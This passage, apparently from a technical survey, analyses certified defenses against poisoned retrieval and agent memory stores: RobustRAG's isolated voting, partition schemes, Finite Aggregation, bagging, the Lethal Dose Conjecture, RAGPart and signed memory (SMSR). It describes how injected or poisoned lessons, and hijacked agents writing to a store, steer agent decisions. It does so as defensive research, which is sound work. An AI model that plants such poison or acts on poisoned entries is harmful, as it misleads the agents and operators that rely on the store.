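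A lower attack success rate does not always mean more correct answers. When GPT-3.5 answered RealtimeQA questions with the false text in its input, RobustRAG cut the attack success rate from 31.6% to 4.6%, but accuracy was 51.6% with and without the defense. In effect, the defense replaced the attacker's answers with other wrong answers and abstentions. This does not help when only correct answers count, but it could matter a great deal to an agent if the attacker's answer would destroy data and an abstention would only delay the work.

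### Stronger attackers and larger groups

Short-answer questions, like multiple-choice ones, have lower certified accuracy when the attacker can modify passages instead of only injecting them. For Mistral with the keyword version, certified accuracy fell from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA and from 26% to 20% on Natural Questions. With the probability version, it fell more, from 37% to 23% and from 29% to 13% respectively. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a developer whose curation step merges lessons.

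Certified accuracy also falls as the number of poisoned passages rises. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral's certified accuracy stayed above 50% with three injected passages out of ten. With five out of ten, it fell to zero, as it must for any method that relies only on the passages.

Larger groups of passages recover some clean accuracy. The probability version lowered Mistral's clean accuracy on RealtimeQA by 7 points when each passage was its own group. Groups of three removed that loss but also lowered certified accuracy. Increasing the number of retrieved passages from 2 to 20 raised both clean and certified accuracy in these tests. Most of the gain came before the tenth passage, since lower-ranked passages tend to add little.

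### Results from later evaluations

Later papers have used RobustRAG's keyword version as a baseline. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested it with eight retrieved passages against the *PoisonedRAG* attack. Shen and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on RobustRAG, used ten passages and a single injected instruction. The table gives accuracy in percent. Shen and colleagues' figures under attack are for a poisoned passage ranked first.

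| Evaluation | Model | Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, RobustRAG | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 61 | 67 | 26 | 66 |
| Tan and colleagues | Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 55 | 57 | 17 | 56 |
| Tan and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Natural Questions | 67 | 48 | 31 | 40 |
| Tan and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | HotpotQA | 55 | 44 | 23 | 31 |
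| Shen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 56.2 | 46.4 | 40 | 44.4 |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Natural Questions | 58.4 | 51.4 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 66.6 | 60.4 | 31.2 | 57.6 |

Isolation protected against poisoning in both evaluations, but its effect on clean accuracy varied widely. On Natural Questions, it raised Mistral's clean accuracy by 6 points in one evaluation and lowered it by about 10 in the other. Tan and colleagues found a loss of 19 points for Vicuna, an older open model of about the same size. Both papers present a competing defense, so their researchers had little reason to tune RobustRAG, and the larger losses may overstate what a careful developer would see. Even so, a developer has to measure the effect on the model the agents will use rather than rely on published figures.

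GPT-4o-mini is the most capable model in the table, and even that dates from 2024. Without a defense, one injected instruction cut its accuracy by more than half. RobustRAG cost it about 6 points on clean queries and gained it about 26 on attacked ones. If p is the share of queries with a poisoned passage at the top rank, the two systems are equally accurate when

66.6(1 − p) + 31.2p = 60.4(1 − p) + 57.6p

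which gives p ≈ 0.19. If all errors are equally bad, the defense is worth using only when about one query in five is under attack. But an attacker chooses errors that do damage. If each error the attacker causes costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even point drops to about 2%. This favors saving isolated answering for decisions that are hard to reverse.

Shen and colleagues also moved the injected instruction to the lowest rank. Undefended accuracy depended heavily on this position. Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 49% with the instruction ranked first and 12% with it ranked tenth, perhaps because text near the end of the prompt influences the model more. RobustRAG stayed within 5 points of its clean accuracy in both positions for every model and task, as expected when the passages never share a prompt.

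When the number of retrieved passages, k, increased from 10 to 50, RobustRAG's clean accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points on RealtimeQA for all three models but rose slightly on Natural Questions. The keyword threshold, which is the number of answers a word must appear in to be kept, may be partly responsible. By default it never exceeds three, so even with 50 passages a stray word survives if it appears in three answers, and an attacker can add a chosen word with three poisoned passages. A system that retrieves more passages should raise this limit.

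*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested poisoned passages that read like ordinary text against a defense modeled on RobustRAG, in which Llama-2-7B answers from each passage separately and the answers go to a vote. With one poisoned document per query, the attack succeeded 57.5% of the time without a defense, 38.2% with five isolated passages and 31.4% with ten. Both rates with the defense are at least twice as high as any Xiang and colleagues found with RobustRAG.

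A single poisoned passage has only one vote, so it should win only when no answer from the clean passages has two. That could happen often if the clean passages contain little about the question or if the model varies the wording of its answers. Qian grouped answers by the similarity of their vectors, which can also put a false answer in the same group as a true one. Part of the 31.4% may not be due to the attack, because the language model judging the outputs counted 21.3% of the undefended answers as successful attacks even when the planted document contained no false claim. The experiment is better evidence that a vote without a margin check is weak than that the counting argument is wrong.

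### Long answers

Long answers lose the most accuracy because a list of keywords can't convey an argument or a sequence of events. In tests by Shen and colleagues, RobustRAG lowered the biography score from 72.9 to 58.6 for Mistral, from 72.6 to 56 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 81 to 61.2 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, lost the most, and its lead over the other two shrank from about 8 points to about 3 to 5. A better model may therefore do little to reduce this loss, because the detail is already gone when the model writes the final text from the keywords.

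Adding up probabilities preserves more performance than combining keywords. In the original tests, the setting tuned for clean performance lowered Llama-2's score on biographies by only 1.2 points, compared with 9.6 for keywords. But this method requires the model's probabilities at every step. The GPT-3.5 interface returned them for only one next word per call, so Xiang and colleagues did not test the method on GPT-3.5 because it would have taken too many calls.

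For a lesson store, this affects questions such as "How do I recover from this failure?" The answer is a procedure, and a list of frequent words doesn't preserve the order of its steps.

### Partial evidence

A passage can be useful without settling the question. One lesson might report that forcing a similar migration left the orders table half converted, but not mention rollback. A person would count this as evidence for A, but a model told to answer only when it finds relevant information may abstain. The lesson then adds nothing to the vote, although in standard RAG it would still strengthen the case for A when read beside the others.

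The loss grows with the number of lessons that only hint at the answer. Suppose six genuine lessons remain after an attacker injects two poisoned ones. If four state that A is right and two hint at it, a model that recognizes the hints gives A a margin of 6, and a stricter model gives it a margin of 4. Both margins exceed the two injected lessons, so both models can certify the answer. If only one lesson states the answer and three hint at it, the margins are 4 and 1, and the stricter model can't certify it.

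A model told to abstain less often may guess from irrelevant lessons. The balance between abstaining too often and guessing differs between models and could explain part of the gap between Mistral and Vicuna, though neither evaluation separates losses due to abstention from other errors. A developer can measure both problems by having people label which option, if any, each test lesson favors, then counting how often the model abstains on a useful lesson and votes on an irrelevant one.

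### Questions that need several passages

Isolation should do the most harm when no single passage contains the answer. For example, neither of the two lessons about the saved checkpoint is enough on its own to decide whether to roll back.

Larger groups are a poor remedy. If the two lessons land at random among ten ranks, they share a prompt one time in nine with groups of two and four times in nine with groups of five. But groups of five leave only two groups, so the vote can't withstand even one poisoned lesson. Certifying the answer with smaller groups would require storing several copies of each lesson, placed so that several groups contain both lessons.

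Tan and colleagues' results on HotpotQA do not show the extra loss expected from separate answering when questions need facts from more than one article. This is a partial test, since HotpotQA's questions are meant to require such facts. With RobustRAG, Vicuna's accuracy fell by 11 points on HotpotQA, compared with 19 on Natural Questions and 14 on MS-MARCO, while Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 2 points.

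This may be because the keyword version can still join facts. If one isolated answer names a film's director and another names the director's birthplace, both may reach the final list, where the model can connect them. Some questions may also be answerable from one passage or from the model's training. A vote between A and B has no later step in which the model can combine facts, so these results don't show that the checkpoint question would be safe.

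The attack on Mistral also succeeded on 24% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 9% on Natural Questions and 12% on MS-MARCO. This fits the same explanation, because a fact that only one or two passages supply is kept only if the threshold is low, which also lets in the attacker's words.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into sub-questions, each answerable from one passage, and running RobustRAG on each. They did not test this idea, and neither did the HotpotQA experiment, which used the ordinary keyword version. The guarantee should carry over if the system derives the sub-questions from the query alone, certifies every sub-answer, and builds the final answer only from those sub-answers. If the split depends on retrieved text, a poisoned lesson could change the sub-questions.

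Even if a question is split correctly, certified accuracy would fall because every step has to succeed. If RobustRAG could certify 38% of sub-questions and its successes were independent, it could certify both parts of only about 14% of two-part questions. At the 71% that Mistral reached on multiple choice, it could certify both parts of about 50%. Splitting is therefore more promising where each part is a choice from a list, such as whether a tool saved a checkpoint (yes, no or unknown). The attacker's budget of k′ passages also applies to each retrieval separately, so the attacker could place k′ in each of the two.

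### Time and computing

RobustRAG makes ten calls where standard RAG makes one, but it need not take ten times as long. The calls can run in parallel, and each one reads a single passage. Xiang and colleagues timed Mistral-7B on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor:

| Task | Undefended | Keywords | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, short answer, 1 example in the prompt | 0.44 s | 1.22 s (2.77×) | 0.51 s (1.16×) |
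| RealtimeQA, short answer, 4 examples in the prompt | 0.46 s | 1.68 s (3.65×) | 1.32 s (2.87×) |
| Biographies | 7.69 s | 14.90 s (1.94×) | 9.62 s (1.25×) |

A multiple-choice vote took 0.62 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds (1.63×). The keyword version is slower because it must wait for all the isolated answers before starting its final answer.

Isolated answering repeats the prompt's examples in every call, so longer examples add more computation. If the instructions, examples and query take up h tokens (word fragments) and each of the k passages takes up ℓ, standard RAG reads h + kℓ tokens and isolated answering reads k(h + ℓ). The difference is (k − 1)h, which doesn't depend on the length of the passages. With ten passages of 200 tokens and h = 200, the total rises from 2,200 tokens to 4,000. With h = 2,000, it rises from 4,000 to 22,000. An agent that includes a long error log in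 its query is closer to the h = 2,000 case. Processing the shared text once and reusing the result for all ten calls would avoid most of the extra computation, if the shared text comes before the passage in the prompt.

Other measurements are much less favorable. Qian reports that the voting defense takes 5 times the normal latency for five passages and 10 times for ten, as expected if the calls run one after another. Tan and colleagues measured 26 to 27 seconds per query for RobustRAG, almost four times as long as for InstructRAG, a defense that has the model reason about which passages to trust. These differences probably reflect how each group ran the calls and on what hardware, so a latency figure means little unless both are reported.

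Certification requires separate computation, which the developer runs, not the agents. For keywords, the procedure has to generate an answer for every combination of words that an attacker could add to or keep off the final list. Fifteen such words give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations for one query. Beyond that number, Xiang and colleagues stop and count the query as uncertified, so part of the gap between clean and certified accuracy may come from this computing limit rather than from attacks that would work.

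## Partitioning the whole store before retrieval

A certificate for a vote over retrieved lessons relies on a limit on k′, the number of poisoned lessons retrieved, but a security team is more likely to have an estimate of t, the number of poisoned entries in the whole store. *PoisonedRAG* showed that an attacker can get nearly all of them retrieved, so a proof has to assume that k′ equals t, up to the length of the retrieved list.

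A certificate for three poisoned lessons in a list of ten therefore covers only three in the whole store. Three lessons are 30% of the list but about 0.26% of a store with 1,140 memories, which is the size of SAP's.

A system can tolerate more poisoned entries by retrieving more lessons, or by dividing the store before searching it, so that a poisoned entry can displace only lessons in its own part from the results. The idea of dividing the store comes from defenses for image classifiers.

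### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi designed Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) to defend against an attacker who can add or remove training examples. A hash of each example assigns it to one of m partitions. DPA trains a separate classifier on each partition, and the classifiers vote on every new input. Adding or removing one example changes only one partition, so it changes at most one vote.

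The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that adding one example never moves another to a different partition. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each partition and fix the random seeds.

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ the number for another class c′. Ties go to the class with the lower number. The certified budget is

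ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

where 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The prediction stays the same for every training set that differs from the current one by at most ρ insertions and deletions. With 10 votes to 4, for example, the budget is 3 if the leader wins ties and 2 if it loses them.

The division by two arises for the same reason as the 2k′ margin rule. An edited example counts twice against the budget because its new version may hash to a different partition. Like the nearest-neighbor guarantee, the theorem holds even if the data is already poisoned.

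Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs in 43 categories (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Training images | Partitions | Accuracy of one classifier | Clean accuracy of the vote | Budget at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
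| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

More partitions mean more votes, but each vote is based on less data. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions raised the budget and lowered clean accuracy by only about 2.5 points. On the two harder datasets, adding partitions lowered both the budget and clean accuracy. The budget for CIFAR-10 is tiny, at nine changes in 50,000 images.

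With 3,000 partitions, each MNIST classifier learned from about 20 images and was wrong half the time, yet their combined vote was right on 93% of digits. This is possible because wrong votes can be split among nine digits, while correct votes all go to one. When an agent chooses between rolling back and forcing the migration through, every wrong vote goes to the same option, so each partition needs to be right more often than not.

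Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who can change only the labels. Since the images are trustworthy, every classifier can learn from all of them, but it uses only the labels in its own partition. With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 90.89%. The equivalent in a lesson store is material that contributors cannot edit, such as the official manual of the migration tool. A developer can put it in every prompt without weakening the guarantee.

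### Overlapping parts, random samples and run-offs

DPA's certificate assumes that every vote the attacker corrupts was a vote for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) replaces this assumption with a more exact count. The method splits the data into m·s small pieces and trains m·s classifiers, each on s of the pieces. Each classifier is still trained on about 1/m of the data, and each example reaches s classifiers, or 1/m of the total.

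Because an example's piece reaches a known set of s classifiers, the defender can check how those classifiers voted. Suppose a share a of them voted for the winner and a share b for the rival. One poisoned example in that piece can then reduce the margin, measured as a share of all votes, by at most

(1/m)(1 + a − b)

This equals DPA's loss of 2/m only if all s classifiers voted for the winner. If half did and a quarter voted for the rival, the loss is 1.25/m. For t poisoned examples, the certificate adds up the t largest losses.

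Finite Aggregation with 50 partitions and s = 32 raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against ten changes from 46.44% to 50.31%. The largest gain on any dataset was 4.77 points. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed little, from 70.15% to 70.44%. But the method needed 1,600 classifiers instead of 50, and a retrieval system would have to do the equivalent extra computation on every query. Fifteen partitions with s = 32 would require 480 language model calls per decision.

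Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample of the data, and the samples may overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) that a vote over all possible samples withstands more poisoned examples as the gap between the top two labels' vote shares grows. Training on every possible sample is infeasible, so they trained 1,000 classifiers and used statistical bounds on the two shares. On MNIST, with samples of 100 images, certified accuracy was 91.1% against 100 poisoned images.

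Bagging's certificates can be wrong with a small probability, whereas DPA's cannot. Wang and colleagues also point out that DPA certifies over 46% of CIFAR-10 images against ten changes, compared with less than 40% for two sampling methods. The comparison depends on the attack, though, because an edited image counts as one change under bagging and two under DPA. With 1,200 partitions, DPA certified 92.11% of MNIST images against 100 insertions or deletions, but only 86.45% against 200, the budget needed to cover 100 edits.

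A few dozen random samples are a poor substitute for partitions, because some examples will land in many samples and an attacker can target those. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs on CIFAR-10, with 50 subsets and an attacker allowed five changes. Of the 10,000 test predictions, it could certify none with random subsets and at least 7,268 with hash-based subsets.

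*Run-Off Election* keeps the partitions but holds the vote in two rounds. The first round selects the two options with the most votes. In the second, every classifier votes for one of those two, including the classifiers that voted for another option in the first round.

Suppose the agent has a third option, C, restoring last night's backup, and 15 partitions vote 7 for A, 4 for B and 4 for C, with ties going to A. A simple vote has a margin of 3 and tolerates one corrupted partition. If every partition that voted for B or C prefers A to the other, A would win either run-off by 11 to 4, and three corrupted partitions could not change that result. But three corrupted partitions could eliminate A in the first round by changing the count to 4, 6 and 5. The first round tolerates only two, so the certificate for the whole procedure is two corrupted partitions, one more than for a simple vote.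 With only two options, a run-off can help only by making abstaining partitions choose.

On the image benchmarks, adding a run-off to DPA or Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to about 5 points. In some cases, DPA with a run-off beat Finite Aggregation with about 1/32 of the training compute.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better vote counting brings only small gains, which may reflect a limit on all defenses that Wang, Levine and Feizi propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). Suppose even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a given test input right with a fixed probability. The conjecture holds that an attacker can then reduce any learner trained on N examples to chance on that input by changing on the order of N/n of them. This attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove examples.

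Intuitively, once N/n of N examples are poisoned, a random draw of n contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs n examples can no longer count on a clean set.

Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for three simple kinds of classification problem. In one, the learner must memorize the labels of M unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of M clean examples, and poisoning a fraction on the order of 1/M of the data defeats it.

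They also give a more general argument. Let U and V be two possible sources of data that call for different answers, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Telling U from V with a fixed confidence takes a number of examples at least proportional to 1/δ. An attacker can make N examples from U indistinguishable from examples from V by changing δN of them on average. As the sources become more similar, the learner therefore needs more examples, and the attacker needs to change a smaller fraction of them. The three-against-three tie among migration lessons was a small case of this problem.

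If the conjecture is true, DPA is close to optimal. Dividing N examples into N/n partitions gives each classifier n examples, just enough to learn from, and the vote then tolerates a fixed fraction of N/n poisoned examples. Tolerating many more requires a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on altered copies of the images, which let the CIFAR-10 classifiers reach similar accuracy with half the data. Doubling the number of partitions then roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples tolerated at similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, that number more than tripled.

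For a lesson store, N would be the number of lessons relevant to a query and n the number a model needs to answer it. A model that needs two lessons instead of four could double the number of poisoned lessons the store tolerates. But the conjecture assumes that examples are independent draws from one source and that the learner relies on them. Lessons are not independent when agents copy from one another, and a language model also uses information from its training. The conjecture also leaves the constant factor open, so N/n is useful for planning but is not a certified bound.

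Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found support for using this ratio to estimate how many partitions a dataset can have before accuracy suffers. They worked with 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, a much larger task than in the earlier tests.

### From training sets to lesson stores

The same counting argument works for retrieval. The guarantee below is proved from Levine and Feizi's theorem, but the accuracy of such a system would have to be measured.

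Each entry receives a permanent identifier, and a hash of the identifier assigns it to one of m partitions. For each query, the system then

1. searches every partition separately and takes the few best matches from each,
2. has the model answer from each partition's matches in a separate prompt, abstaining if they are not relevant,
3. takes a vote among the answers.

If the t poisoned entries were removed from the store, every other entry would stay in the same partition. A partition with no poisoned entries would not change, so its search results, prompt and answer would stay the same. At most t answers could change, and each change would shift the margin by at most 2. If the observed margin is greater than 2t, removing the poisoned entries would not change the winner of the vote.

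This argument does not depend on a poisoned entry's rank, because even an entry that would rank first in the whole store can displace lessons only within its own partition. Thirty poisoned entries in one partition can therefore change only that partition's single vote.

When the system searches each partition separately, an injected lesson can only push out a lesson from the group it joins. The agent can therefore apply the rule directly to the votes it sees, however many lessons each prompt contains. Grouping a single retrieved list does not allow this, because an injected lesson can join one group and push a lesson out of another.

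The choice of identifier affects the proof. A running counter fails because adding a poisoned entry raises the number of every later honest lesson by one, which moves each of them to another partition. A hash of the text works, but editing an entry can then change two partitions, as in DPA. A random number drawn independently for each entry, and kept when the entry is edited, limits an edit to one partition. The proof holds even if the attacker can predict which partition an entry will join, because it already assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned entry is in a different partition.

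The number of partitions must not depend on the size of the store either. If the system adds a partition for every hundred new lessons, an attacker can submit just enough lessons to trigger a reshuffle.

### Sixty lessons in fifteen partitions

Suppose the store holds 60 lessons about one kind of migration failure, and the model needs about four of them to answer reliably. Dividing 60 by 4 suggests 15 partitions. If all 15 vote for A, the margin is 15, and the answer is certified against up to seven poisoned entries anywhere in the store, because 2 × 7 = 14 is less than 15. If the vote is 11 to 4, the margin is 7, and the certificate covers up to three poisoned entries.

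Partitioning is worth considering mainly when the model has to read several lessons together. If one lesson were enough to answer, the agent would do better without partitions, retrieving all 60 lessons, answering from each separately and taking a vote. If all 60 answers agreed, the result would tolerate 29 poisoned lessons.

Hashing also distributes the lessons unevenly. With 15 partitions, the average is four relevant lessons each, but chance will leave many partitions with fewer. The expected numbers follow from the binomial distribution:

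| Partitions | Average number of relevant lessons in each | Expected number of partitions with at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 4 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.1 |

If every partition with fewer than four relevant lessons abstains, 15 partitions produce only eight or nine votes, and even a unanimous result tolerates only three or four poisoned entries. Twelve partitions would tolerate about as many with fewer model calls. Tolerating seven poisoned entries is therefore a best case. It requires relevant lessons to be spread evenly across partitions, or a model that can often answer from fewer than four.

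Distributing the lessons evenly would make an entry's partition depend on which other entries exist, so one insertion could move many honest lessons to different partitions. Levine and Feizi did distribute examples evenly in their version for label attacks, because the attacker could not change the images that determined the order.

Partitioning also increases the number of tokens processed per query. If each lesson takes up 200 tokens and the instructions and query another 200, fifteen prompts with four lessons each use 15,000 tokens, compared with 2,200 for standard RAG with ten lessons. Wang and Feizi reduced the computation for image classifiers by making each one smaller. With 16 partitions, total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but classifying 50,000 images in large batches took 77.9 seconds instead of 13.6. A lesson store has no classifiers to train, so it would not save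 any training time. A developer could use a smaller language model for each partition, but if that model needs more lessons per answer, the store supports fewer partitions.

### Shared steps that break the proof

The guarantee requires that entries in one partition never affect another partition's answer. Ordinary retrieval software shares work across the whole store in several places, any of which can violate this condition.

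A reranker, a model that reorders search results before the main model reads them, preserves the proof only if it never compares lessons from different partitions. Some keyword search engines cause a subtler problem because they weight each word by its rarity in the whole store, so adding one entry slightly changes every score. Levine and Feizi found a similar problem in the image classifier they started from, which scaled its inputs using averages over the full training set. They recomputed the averages within each partition, and a search engine can compute its word counts the same way.

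Deduplicating across the whole store is more dangerous than deduplicating within each partition, because one poisoned lesson could cause the removal of honest near-duplicates from several partitions at once. Deduplicating within each partition limits the damage to one vote.

Merging lessons from different partitions does the most harm. If a curation agent reads related lessons from the whole store and rewrites each in light of the others, one poisoned lesson can alter text in every partition, and limiting t no longer bounds the number of corrupted votes. The same problem arises when an agent reads lessons from all the partitions and writes a new one from them. Curation is safe if the agent works on one partition at a time and carries nothing over to the next.

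### Assigning by contributor

Hashing the contributor's identity instead of the entry's puts everything one agent writes into a single partition. By the same proof, d dishonest contributors can corrupt at most d partitions, so the answer is safe when the margin is greater than 2d.

If one compromised agent writes 40 poisoned lessons, they could reach all 15 partitions when lessons are assigned by entry, but they control only one vote when lessons are assigned by contributor. Limiting how many lessons each contributor can write only partly closes this gap. With a limit of five, a unanimous vote of 15 partitions, which tolerates seven poisoned entries, covers just one dishonest contributor, because two could write ten.

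Assigning lessons to partitions by contributor spreads the evidence less evenly. Suppose 12 agents wrote the 60 relevant lessons, five each. Hashing these agents into 15 partitions puts relevant lessons in only about 8.4 partitions on average. If eight partitions vote and agree, the answer tolerates three dishonest contributors. When one or two agents wrote most of the lessons on a topic, assignment by contributor can certify almost nothing about it, although any scheme offers little protection with so few contributors.

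The contributor's identity must also be hard for an attacker to create in large numbers. If any user can create new agents, hashing each agent's name lets an attacker reach more partitions by creating more agents. Hashing the name of the team or customer responsible for the agent is safer, but leaves fewer contributors to spread across the partitions.

### Splitting documents instead of the store

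In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) adapt DPA's idea differently. They object that answering from each passage separately assumes that every useful document is sufficient by itself, that the retriever finds enough of them, and that making many model calls is practical. Partitioning the store relaxes the first assumption, but it requires even more relevant documents and still needs many calls.

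The RAGPart defense works entirely at the retrieval stage. It cuts each document into N fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors within every combination of, say, two fragments. Each combination yields a separate search index for the whole store. The system searches all the indexes and gives the model the documents that appear most often in the results, in the usual single prompt.

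RAGPart defends against an attacker who adds text to a document to make it match a query. If the added text sits in one fragment, it affects only the combinations that include that fragment, and averaging with a clean fragment dilutes it further. Earlier work on partition voting guarantees robustness when fewer than (N − 1)/2 fragments are poisoned. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that this condition is not enough when the system selects several documents, and that selecting only one restores the guarantee but can make retrieval much less useful.

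For example, if five fragments are taken in pairs, one poisoned fragment appears in 4 of the 10 pairs, so the document can rank high in four of the ten searches. Although that is a minority, it may be enough for the document to be kept if the system keeps the ten most frequent documents.

For a lesson store, the condition usually fails simply because the attacker writes the whole lesson, so every fragment is poisoned. RAGPart could still help when someone has inserted a poisoned paragraph into a long, legitimate document, and a developer could combine it with partitioning as long as each partition has its own indexes. RAGPart does not limit the effect of a poisoned lesson once it is retrieved.

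### One poisoned store, many queries

The certificates so far each cover a single query, but a fleet sends thousands of different queries to the same store. A limit on k′ applies to each query separately, so an attacker allowed one poisoned lesson per query could place a thousand in a store that handles a thousand kinds of failure.

The limit t applies to the number of poisoned entries in the whole store. Each certificate holds for every possible choice of t entries, so no attack within that limit can change any of the certified answers. If 80 of 100 test queries have correct answers certified for t = 3, at least 80 answers stay correct under any attack with three entries. A task that depends on ten decisions is certified only if all ten are, so the share of certified tasks may be below 80%.

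The figure of 80 may be too pessimistic, however, because it counts the other 20 answers as lost, and the attacker may be unable to change them all with the same three entries. Suppose that on each of two queries, seven partitions vote for the right answer, six vote for the wrong one and two abstain, with ties going to the right answer. Suppose also that no partition votes for the right answer on both queries. One poisoned entry can then overturn either answer but not both, so at least one always survives, even though certificates for single queries guarantee neither.

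Chen and colleagues compute a collective certificate, which is the largest number of predictions that one attack can change at the same time. They give each partition a variable that is 1 if the attacker corrupts it and 0 if not, limit the sum to the attacker's budget, and search for the choice that changes the most predictions. Exact solutions can take exponential time, so for larger problems they split the test inputs into small batches, solve each batch separately and add up the numbers of changed predictions. The total is still a valid upper bound, because letting the attacker choose a different attack for each batch can never lower it.

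On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions and up to ten insertions or deletions, single-input certificates guaranteed that 5,320 of 10,000 predictions would not change, while the collective certificate guaranteed 5,912. Wang and colleagues found that the two kinds of guarantee differed by less than one percentage point against a single change.

Like single-query certificates, the Lethal Dose Conjecture considers only one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the power of attacks on many inputs at once, because poison that works for one input may be useless for another.

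The collective certificate probably also overestimates the attacker's power when the partitions hold lessons. It assumes that a poisoned entry controls its partition's answer to every query, but a lesson written to match a migration error is unlikely to be retrieved for a question about image compression. A tighter certificate would require a bound on how many different queries one entry can match, and that bound depends on the retriever.

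Counting each query once can also understate the harm an attack does. If a third of a fleet's calls concern one type of migration, an attacker who changes the answer for that migration affects a third of the fleet's work. A developer can allow for this by weighting each query in Chen and colleagues' calculation by how often agents ask it and how much damage a wrong answer would do.

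## Voting over random samples of retrieved entries

Dividing a store works only if it holds enough relevant lessons to supply every partition. A system can instead retrieve one list of entries from the whole store and answer several times, each time from a random sample of the list. This resembles bagging, but it samples retrieved entries instead of training data. *SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval), a June 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Tarun Sharma, uses this method to defend agent memory. The defense signs entries to block those from outsiders, and takes a vote over the answers to limit the harm that legitimate users can do.

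Sharma presents SMSR as the first certified defense for a memory that agents keep writing to while they use it, arguing that earlier certificates assume a fixed corpus and a known limit on the poisoned passages retrieved. But the counting argument for a vote depends only on the list of entries the agent has when it answers, not on when those entries were written. Like the earlier certificates, SMSR's bound also needs a limit on the poisoned entries in that list.

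### What signing stops

Every normal write passes through a server that holds a secret key. The server uses HMAC-SHA256, a standard method, to compute a tag from the key and the entry's content, session and time. At retrieval, the system ignores any entry without a valid tag. An attacker may be able to write to the database directly, perhaps through a misconfigured cloud service, but without the key has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag. In Sharma's tests, signing entries this way cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero.

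Signing alone did not stop attacks submitted through legitimate users, which still succeeded 93–100% of the time. The server signs whatever arrives by the normal route, so a hijacked coding agent that submits a lesson in favor of forcing migrations through gets a valid tag. A signature also doesn't show where an agent got its information. *MemLineage* (2026) describes agents that summarize poisoned text and store the summary as their own, so it also records which earlier entries each new one derives from.

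SMSR checks only that a tag is valid, so someone with access to a lesson store's database could copy one outdated but properly signed lesson twenty times, and every copy would pass. The store should accept each tag only once. Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all earlier entries. A fleet of agents would lose its lessons each time unless the operator signed them again.

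*SMSR* claims to prove that no filter can give a useful certificate by examining content alone, and concludes that signing is necessary. The theorem is false as stated, because a filter that rejects every entry admits no poison. The conclusion is also too strong, because RobustRAG provides certificates without signatures by assuming a limit on the number of poisoned passages. Signing helps enforce such a limit, but quotas on each contributor are still needed.

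### Deriving the bound

After discarding unsigned entries, SMSR retrieves the m entries most similar to the query. It draws k of them at random and has the model answer from that sample. It does this n times, drawing from all m entries each time. A second language model, the judge, labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither". The system returns the first answer with the most frequent label. The tests use m = 20, k = 5 and n = 5.

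Let t′ be the number of poisoned entries among the m retrieved. The chance that a sample contains at least one of them is

q = 1 − C(m − t′, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries out of m. With one poisoned entry among 20, q = 5/20 = 0.25, since each sample takes a quarter of the list. The poisoned entry's rank makes no difference once it is on the list, which removes the advantage that the *MemoryGraft* records had from ranking well.

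The proof then assumes the worst about contaminated samples, namely that each one produces a malicious answer. It also assumes that clean samples never do. A malicious majority among five runs then requires at least three contaminated samples, and the chance of that is at most

δ = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

For q = 0.25, the three terms are 0.0879, 0.0146 and 0.0010, which add up to 10.4%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

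| Poisoned entries among 20 | Chance that a sample is contaminated | Bound with five runs | Bound with seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
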